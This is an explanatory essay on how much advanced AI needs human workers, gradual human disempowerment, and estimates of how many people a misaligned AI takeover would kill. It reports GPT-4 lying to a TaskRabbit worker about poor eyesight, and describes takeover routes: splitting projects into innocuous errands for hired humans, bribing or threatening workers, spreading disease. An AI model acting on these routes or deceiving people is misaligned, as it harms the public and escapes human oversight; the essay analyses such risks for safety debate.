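Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, and the main limit would then be how fast factories could build them. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, after ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. That total is in the same range as the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs today. But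 it would be enough only if each robot could do a person's job and kept working for years, which Lee doubts.

Chipmaking also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on the workers' tasks because automating them is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

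People might stay protected even after an AI stopped needing them, because it could not be sure it knew enough to run the factories without them until it had done so for some time. Unfortunately, chipmakers have good commercial reasons to test this themselves.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast machine industry could grow once AI could do all human cognitive work. Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A steel mill, for example, needs electricity and machinery, and power stations and machine makers need steel. If robots did all the work, the economy could make everything it needed, including more robots. Binder estimates that it could make a second copy of itself in about a year, or somewhat under two years allowing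 for the time it takes to build things.

Today's economy grows slowly because new factories need workers to staff them. Binder expects a slow start even with capable AI, because there are very few robots to begin with. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two the second.

Lee's doubts about robot hands only slightly weaken this estimate. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook. So crude hands can do skilled work if a good enough mind controls them. He also finds that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly, which is roughly the extra cost if robots wore out ten times as fast. But the estimate starts from when AI can do everything a person can do at a desk, and Binder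 doesn't claim to know whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

If machines could do all but a few jobs, the remaining ones would hold industry back only briefly. If one task in 20 still needed a person, all workers could move to that task and leave the other 19 to machines, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. Everyone might have a job during that period, and Binder thinks AI would probably have learned the last tasks by the end of it.

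### Progress at desks and in factories

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI is catching up with people faster in desk work than in factory work. According to Binder, by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. But AI agents were still clumsy at some ordinary work. Binder compared watching one run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand, and he had tried and failed to automate his own job.

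Robots have improved too, from a lower base. Binder reports they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but nobody yet sells one that can do this for most jobs. Cotra agrees that the thousands of humanoids now coming out of factories are not very useful.

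Lee expects companies to keep combining specialised machines with people. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as somebody carries the parts to it. This could leave people doing the last 1 to 5% of the work for a long time. They would also have to be spread out, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile to handle what its machines can't.

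An AI can also hire people to do things it can't do itself, including physical tasks. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers helped the model with parts of the test. By February 2026 there was a website, RentAHuman, where people list their skills and hourly rates and AI agents can book them to collect a parcel, take photographs or attend a meeting. In its early weeks the site had far more people looking for work than agents offering it.

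These agents mostly act for human customers, so the people they hire are still working for other people. But a misaligned AI could use the same arrangement to get physical work done before it had any robots. It could divide a project into errands so small that no worker knew what they were for. One worker's refusal would matter little if thousands of others were waiting to accept the errand. People could use the AI's dependence against it only if they knew what it was doing and refused together.

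*The industrial explosion* describes a whole economy organised this way. In the first stage, AIs direct human workers, which raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots take over only in the second stage. Lee thinks a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces, doing exactly what an AI told them, might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

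Cotra is most worried about what happens once AI needs only a few thousand people. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep a large society going and avoid provoking a general strike, but one that needs a few thousand could threaten or bribe them, or find that many willing volunteers. She wants someone to work out how many people AI needs today and track the number as it shrinks.

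### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose a great deal as AI comes to need them less, even if no AI ever turns against them. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not work without people's contributions. As AI replaces those contributions, the pressure to serve people weakens.

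Companies have needed workers, and customers with wages to spend. If most spending came from automated firms buying from each other, industry would have less reason to produce things people want. Binder's fastest-growing economy, for instance, makes mostly machinery, materials and energy rather than consumer goods.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Culture has depended on people to notice it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined everyone who adopted them tended to die out. If AIs produced most writing and video, and other AIs responded to it, ideas could spread without benefiting people.

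Losses in one area could also worsen losses in the others. People with less money would have less influence over politicians, who might then do less to protect people's incomes. AI-made media could also persuade people that handing over more decisions is wise.

In this account, each AI could do what its company or government department asked while the companies and departments themselves gradually stopped serving people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They also argue that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They think it could even end in human extinction, because people need a lot of the world's resources to live well.

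*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way to get it back. More automation alone does not show that this is happening. People who had lost their influence might still keep their formal authority, much as British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the money is spent.

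### A state that no longer lives off its workers

A hypothetical government cares only about its own revenue. It raises $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from industry, and spends $30 billion on schools and clinics. If it closed them, workers would become less skilled and less healthy, and would pay $45 billion less in tax. Later, automated industry pays most of the tax and workers pay very little.

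| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Tax from industry | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Saved by closing schools and clinics | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax lost by closing them | $45 billion | At most $10 billion |
| Effect on the government's budget | $15 billion worse off | At least $20 billion better off |
| Share of yearly revenue lost if workers pay no tax for a month | 6.7% | 0.4% |

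The government is now twice as rich and could easily pay for better schools, but it no longer gains anything from them. A month-long strike once seriously threatened its finances but would now barely affect them. If its police and army were also mostly machines, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

Real governments care about more than revenue, and oil states give some idea of how much this helps their people. Binder writes that rulers who live off oil can ignore their people and often do, and warns that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Its government saves much of its oil revenue in a fund for future generations. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous benefits but much less say in government, and the migrant workers who do most of the labour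 there get far less of both.

Political scientists disagree about how strong the pattern is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of the pressures that helped create them, at least for half a century and among democratic neighbours. But even oil states have needed people to staff their armies, ministries and oil fields, so they are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

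### Ownership, votes and AI representatives

One objection is that people would own the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that governments might stop looking after citizens whose labour they did not need. He thinks power would then pass to a few business executives, officials and owners of capital. But he finds it hard to see how they could lose power too if their AIs did what they were told.

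Competition might make powerful people give up control. A chief executive who insisted on understanding every decision could lose business to a rival who let an AI decide, and a general could face the same choice in a war. Each might hand over a little more control to avoid losing everything at once. Davidson's objection is still strong against the claim that all humans would be disempowered, because powerful people usually notice when they are losing power and try to stop it, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else.

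Wider ownership would help, but it would make people more reliant on whoever enforced their property rights. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state benefit has no wages to fall back on if the government takes that income away.

People would also have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through a special kind of company with human owners, considers whether this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that people could still elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute money to those who lost their jobs. The vote is probably the best protection available while elections decide who holds power. But it works only if officials and soldiers carry out the result, which they have been more likely to do when the government needed the public's cooperation to function. Voters might also form their opinions mostly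 by talking to persuasive AIs.

If everyone instead had an AI that faithfully represented their interests, it could warn them about a bad law, manage their investments and negotiate for them. Voters who could see that a policy would leave them powerless might reject it.

However, companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more computing power. At present, a person who sues a large company can sometimes outwit it, because the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap AI would have less chance against an expensive one. A company's AIs could also share information and work towards the same goal, while millions of personal AIs would work for people who wanted different things. So personal AIs would help, but people would probably still need a government on their side.

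In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the more general criticism that gradual scenarios treat technology as something that happens to a passive society. They include many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow the process down. In practice, people form movements, go on strike, pass laws and change their minds, often in response to what they expect rather than what has already happened. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. A widespread belief that AI was about to make people powerless could likewise cause a political upheaval before it came true.

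This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people become irrelevant without resisting. British kings fought to keep their power, and one was executed. But resistance works better when the other side needs something from the people resisting. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's oil exports and helped to bring down the Shah. If machines had run the oil fields, the workers would have needed another way to stop the oil. Binder adds that a country that banned the robots would fall behind any that allowed them, so even a movement that succeeded in one country might not be enough. People who want lasting guarantees from governments and AI companies have a much better chance of getting them while both still need human workers.

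## 2023 to 2026: the cost of sparing humanity and the odds of extinction

Once AIs could run power stations and factories by themselves, people would have little left to bargain with. Whether people survived an AI takeover would then depend on what the AI gained by killing them and whether it had any motive to spare them. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has tried to estimate both, mostly in blog posts and comments.

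### How an indifferent AI could kill everyone

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people could still have a reason to burn living things for fuel, because they contain energy. He said, citing the figure from memory, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that used this fuel could launch its first spacecraft slightly sooner. The Sun offers vastly more energy, but the AI could use both, as long as it got more energy from a forest than it spent on harvesting it.

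Soares's figure is about right for land, but the total energy is small. Everything alive on Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²² joules, less than two days of the sunlight that reaches the planet. An AI short of energy might want it early on, but that energy would matter little later.

Soares thought an AI would find it easier to kill people than to guard against any rival AI they might build. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that an AI could give each person several superintelligent guards for not much more energy than the person's own body uses. That is a good answer for an AI with plenty of chips and robots, but a newly powerful one might have neither.

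The growth of industry is a more serious danger. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, argued in 2023 that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people incidentally. Waste heat alone could do it. By one later estimate, releasing extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. That is roughly 100 times as much energy as people use today. At 1,000 times, the warming would be about 7°C, and an industry that doubled every year would get there in ten years. (Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the planet anyway.)

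### Leaving Earth some sunlight

Some optimists reply that the solar system is so big that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone. In 2024 Yudkowsky worked out what this would take if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of its own radius, r. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere, so Earth's share is

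πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r/2d)².

With r at 6,400 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than a billionth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. His fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

MIRI's essay argues that even if an AI were satisfied with much less than the whole Sun, developers would keep going until they had one that pursued its goals harder. For example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

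Readers of the MIRI essay objected that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million so far by one reader's count. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had, a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. But the essay argues only that an AI's wealth gives it no reason to spare people unless it also wants to, and doesn't show that an AI would not want to.

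A later forum post modelled how the collectors would darken Earth, using a design that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. Machines dismantle Mercury for materials, and the first collectors power further mining. The project takes 31 years, but because it grows exponentially, Earth's sunlight barely changes for the first 27. It falls by a few per cent in the next year and almost disappears in the last two or three, so people might notice very little until shortly before it was too late. The land would freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries.

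In the model, an AI could keep Earth lit by leaving an empty band in the shell of collectors, so that none ever came between Earth and the Sun. The post says this band would take up about 1/25,000 of the shell, nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure, because it would have to cover Earth's whole orbit. Collectors that could move aside as Earth passed would reduce the loss to his figure.

These numbers are based on treating the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth, so at Mercury's distance an empty band would have to take up about 0.7% of the shell for Earth to get full sunlight. However, the AI could put more collectors farther out to catch the light that passed through the band and missed Earth, so the energy it gave up could still be tiny. Someone would also have to keep the band clear for as long as people needed it, since broken collectors could drift into it.

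### What sparing people would cost

Christiano thought that the collectors mattered much less than the delay. Keeping Earth habitable while industry grew might slow an AI down by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies, but the loss is slight because galaxies slip out of reach over billions of years. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He added that if AI developed as abruptly as MIRI expects, the delay might be only hours or days, so an AI would give up even less by sparing people.

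Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's 2025 notes on deaths from AI takeover. Preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take even less. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take only a trillionth.

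In the comments, Greenblatt suggested that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding. This would probably take less than a month. Keeping most industry off Earth would delay the AI by up to three years, though probably less than one.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose whichever option satisfied it and used the fewest resources. The species would survive in a shelter, and everyone now alive might too, but they would have lost the Earth and would depend on the AI for air.

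### Whether an AI would care even slightly

If sparing people takes so little, even a very weak wish to do so might be enough. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's yearly income at about $100, and people willingly spend far more on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too. The more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one is for treating people kindly, and training would do almost nothing to remove such a weak preference.

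*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a language model might pick up some kindness towards people from the human writing it is trained on. Most people wouldn't want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if they could save it safely while giving up almost nothing, and the model might come to see people in a similar way. The octopuses would still have no say in what humans did with the rest of the universe, and people might likewise have no say in what an AI did with it.

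Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help, even if the AI picked up such a wish. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

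The AI's other preferences could also distort its wish to preserve humanity. It might remove whatever it disliked about people, much as people who love nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved, so people might not recognise a very different mind's version of it as kind.

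This is a strong argument against expecting a good life from an AI that cares a tiny bit. It is a weaker argument that humans would go extinct, because several of these bad futures still contain living people. A world stuck with the values of the 2020s would be full of people, though the nematode paradise might not have any.

Readers also disagree about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. Suppose an AI gains 1,000 points for each star it controls and loses one point for each person it kills. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars, so the AI wouldn't kill them to gain one solar system. But if sparing them meant losing a single galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would let them all die, even if it could reach a billion other galaxies. The point values come from a sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes, and the example of the lost galaxy comes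 from another reader.

Greenblatt replied in the same Redwood Research discussion that by "slight care" he means being willing to spend a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks such care is natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The objector called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to large numbers. The objector is probably right if an AI cares only about how much of something the universe ends up containing, but Greenblatt is probably right if it has anything like a rule against killing. Today's chatbots seem to have learned some such rules, but nobody knows whether they would survive in an AI that had taken over.

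### When slight care would not be enough

Greenblatt lists several cases in which an AI might care a little about people and they would die anyway. In one, the AI is impatient. An AI that valued everything 5% less for each year it waited would lose about 0.4% of that value by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. However, a very impatient AI would also gain less from a slow takeover, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

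Several AIs might also be racing each other. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and one stops growing for a month to move people to safety. It will then be about 6% smaller than its rival, and will stay that far behind if both keep growing at the same rate. That loss is more than 50 million times a billionth. The AIs could agree to stop together, but only if each trusted the other or could check that it had stopped. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

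The AI might also never get round to sparing humanity. People and organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these take few resources. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI capable enough to run a huge industrial expansion.

Killing during the takeover is harder to rule out, since an AI's slight care for humans would do little to prevent it. A weak AI might spread a disease to stop people from fighting back, and failed takeover attempts could kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one of them would gain from mass killing.

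Greenblatt replied to a reader who expected such killing that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because violence provokes resistance. An AI could gain power gradually and might want to keep human allies for a while. Critics answered that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI may want neither. The comparison with coups is much less useful once an AI no longer needs human help.

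An AI might even want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, because training left it with odd desires about them. Greenblatt puts the chance that this would cause many deaths at only about 8%.

### How the estimates differ

Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and expects it to kill about half of the people alive at the time. Extinction here means the takeover kills every human within 300 years. Anyone the AI uploads against their will counts as dead, unless they would accept the upload on reflection.

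He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks an AI is 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive has an 80% chance of being enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70% chance that the AI has a sufficient motive. He raises this to about 75%, because the AI might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. He therefore estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

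He then adds a 5% chance that the takeover itself wipes people out, if industry doesn't, and a 4% chance that the AI does so because it wants to. If the three risks are treated as independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 22%, close to his figure of 25%. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or 26%, which brings expected deaths to about half of all people.

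Much of this optimism depends on aliens or people elsewhere rewarding an AI for sparing humanity. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough at about 35%. If such rewards were impossible and nothing else changed, the 70% in his calculation would fall to 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%. The sceptical reader gave all the motives together no more than a 10 to 15% chance, and care learned in training only about 1%. That reader thought developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably also have prevented the takeover.

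John Clark Levin, another critic of Greenblatt, expects either very few people or nearly everyone to die. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil. They would either stop the AI early or lose, and an AI that had beaten them would have a reason to kill the survivors. People would also be much easier to kill once hospitals, power grids and armies had collapsed. He compares this to plane crashes, where most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the people on board.

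The comparison to a plane crash is only partly convincing, because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while a wider disaster can spare many people. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people and then subsided. But an AI that killed people deliberately could look for survivors, so Levin's argument is stronger in that case.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive, or only a tiny number in something like a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89% of people. That figure follows if half of the people die in the middle group, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89%, but the calculation leaves out any takeover that kills hardly anyone. If a third of the 63% (21 points) were such takeovers, the expected share killed in a takeover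 would be 33 ÷ 58, or 57%, not far from Greenblatt's estimate.

The table sets out the assumptions behind each view.

| | Would the AI have a motive to spare people? | Other important assumptions | Result if misaligned AIs take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably not, and a slight one would probably go wrong | Edited humans and most copies don't count as survivors | Almost certainly everyone dies |
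| Levin | No figure; AIs may act irrationally | People fight back; few outcomes lie in the middle | About 89% of people die, leaving out takeovers with few deaths |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 85% likely, with payment counting for more than care | A slight motive is usually enough | 25% chance of extinction; about half of people die |
| Christiano | At least 50% likely to care a little | War between AIs is the main danger | About a 50% chance that billions die |

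Nobody has seen an AI take over, so all of these numbers are judgements, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative. The calculations are still useful because they show which guesses matter most. Greenblatt thinks that raising expected deaths from 25% to 90% shouldn't change what most people do about AI. Soares, who disagrees with him about the odds, said they agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep people like animals in a zoo.

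### Hinton's maternal instincts

These estimates mostly concern AIs that nobody has successfully taught to care about people. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to teach them to care, by giving them "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

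Hinton's proposal relies on AIs caring about people, not on people being useful to them. A mother wouldn't exchange her baby for one that ate less, even though it does no work and needs a great deal of looking after. Hinton also expects most such AIs to want to keep this maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. The tendency of AIs to protect their own goals, usually a source of danger, would then protect people. But any AIs that didn't keep the instinct could still start a race.

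But nobody knows how to create such an instinct reliably. Evolution produced it in mothers over millions of years, and mainly for their own young. An AI's version would have to cover billions of unrelated people and keep working once the AI was far more powerful than it had been during training.

Competition also works against the idea. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that developers could still make AIs that care about people, "but nobody's putting much effort into that". He exaggerates, since companies do train their models to avoid harming people, but they compete mainly on what the models can do. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%. That figure isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes that a takeover has already happened.

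The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that language models are not beings, only interactive fiction that predicts what real beings would say. He may be right that they feel nothing, but people's survival would depend on what an AI did, and reliable protection would be enough for that.

A mother also controls nearly everything about her baby's life. If developers copied only the protective part of the maternal instinct, and not the wish to see children become independent, they might get an AI that kept people safe but never let them run their own lives.
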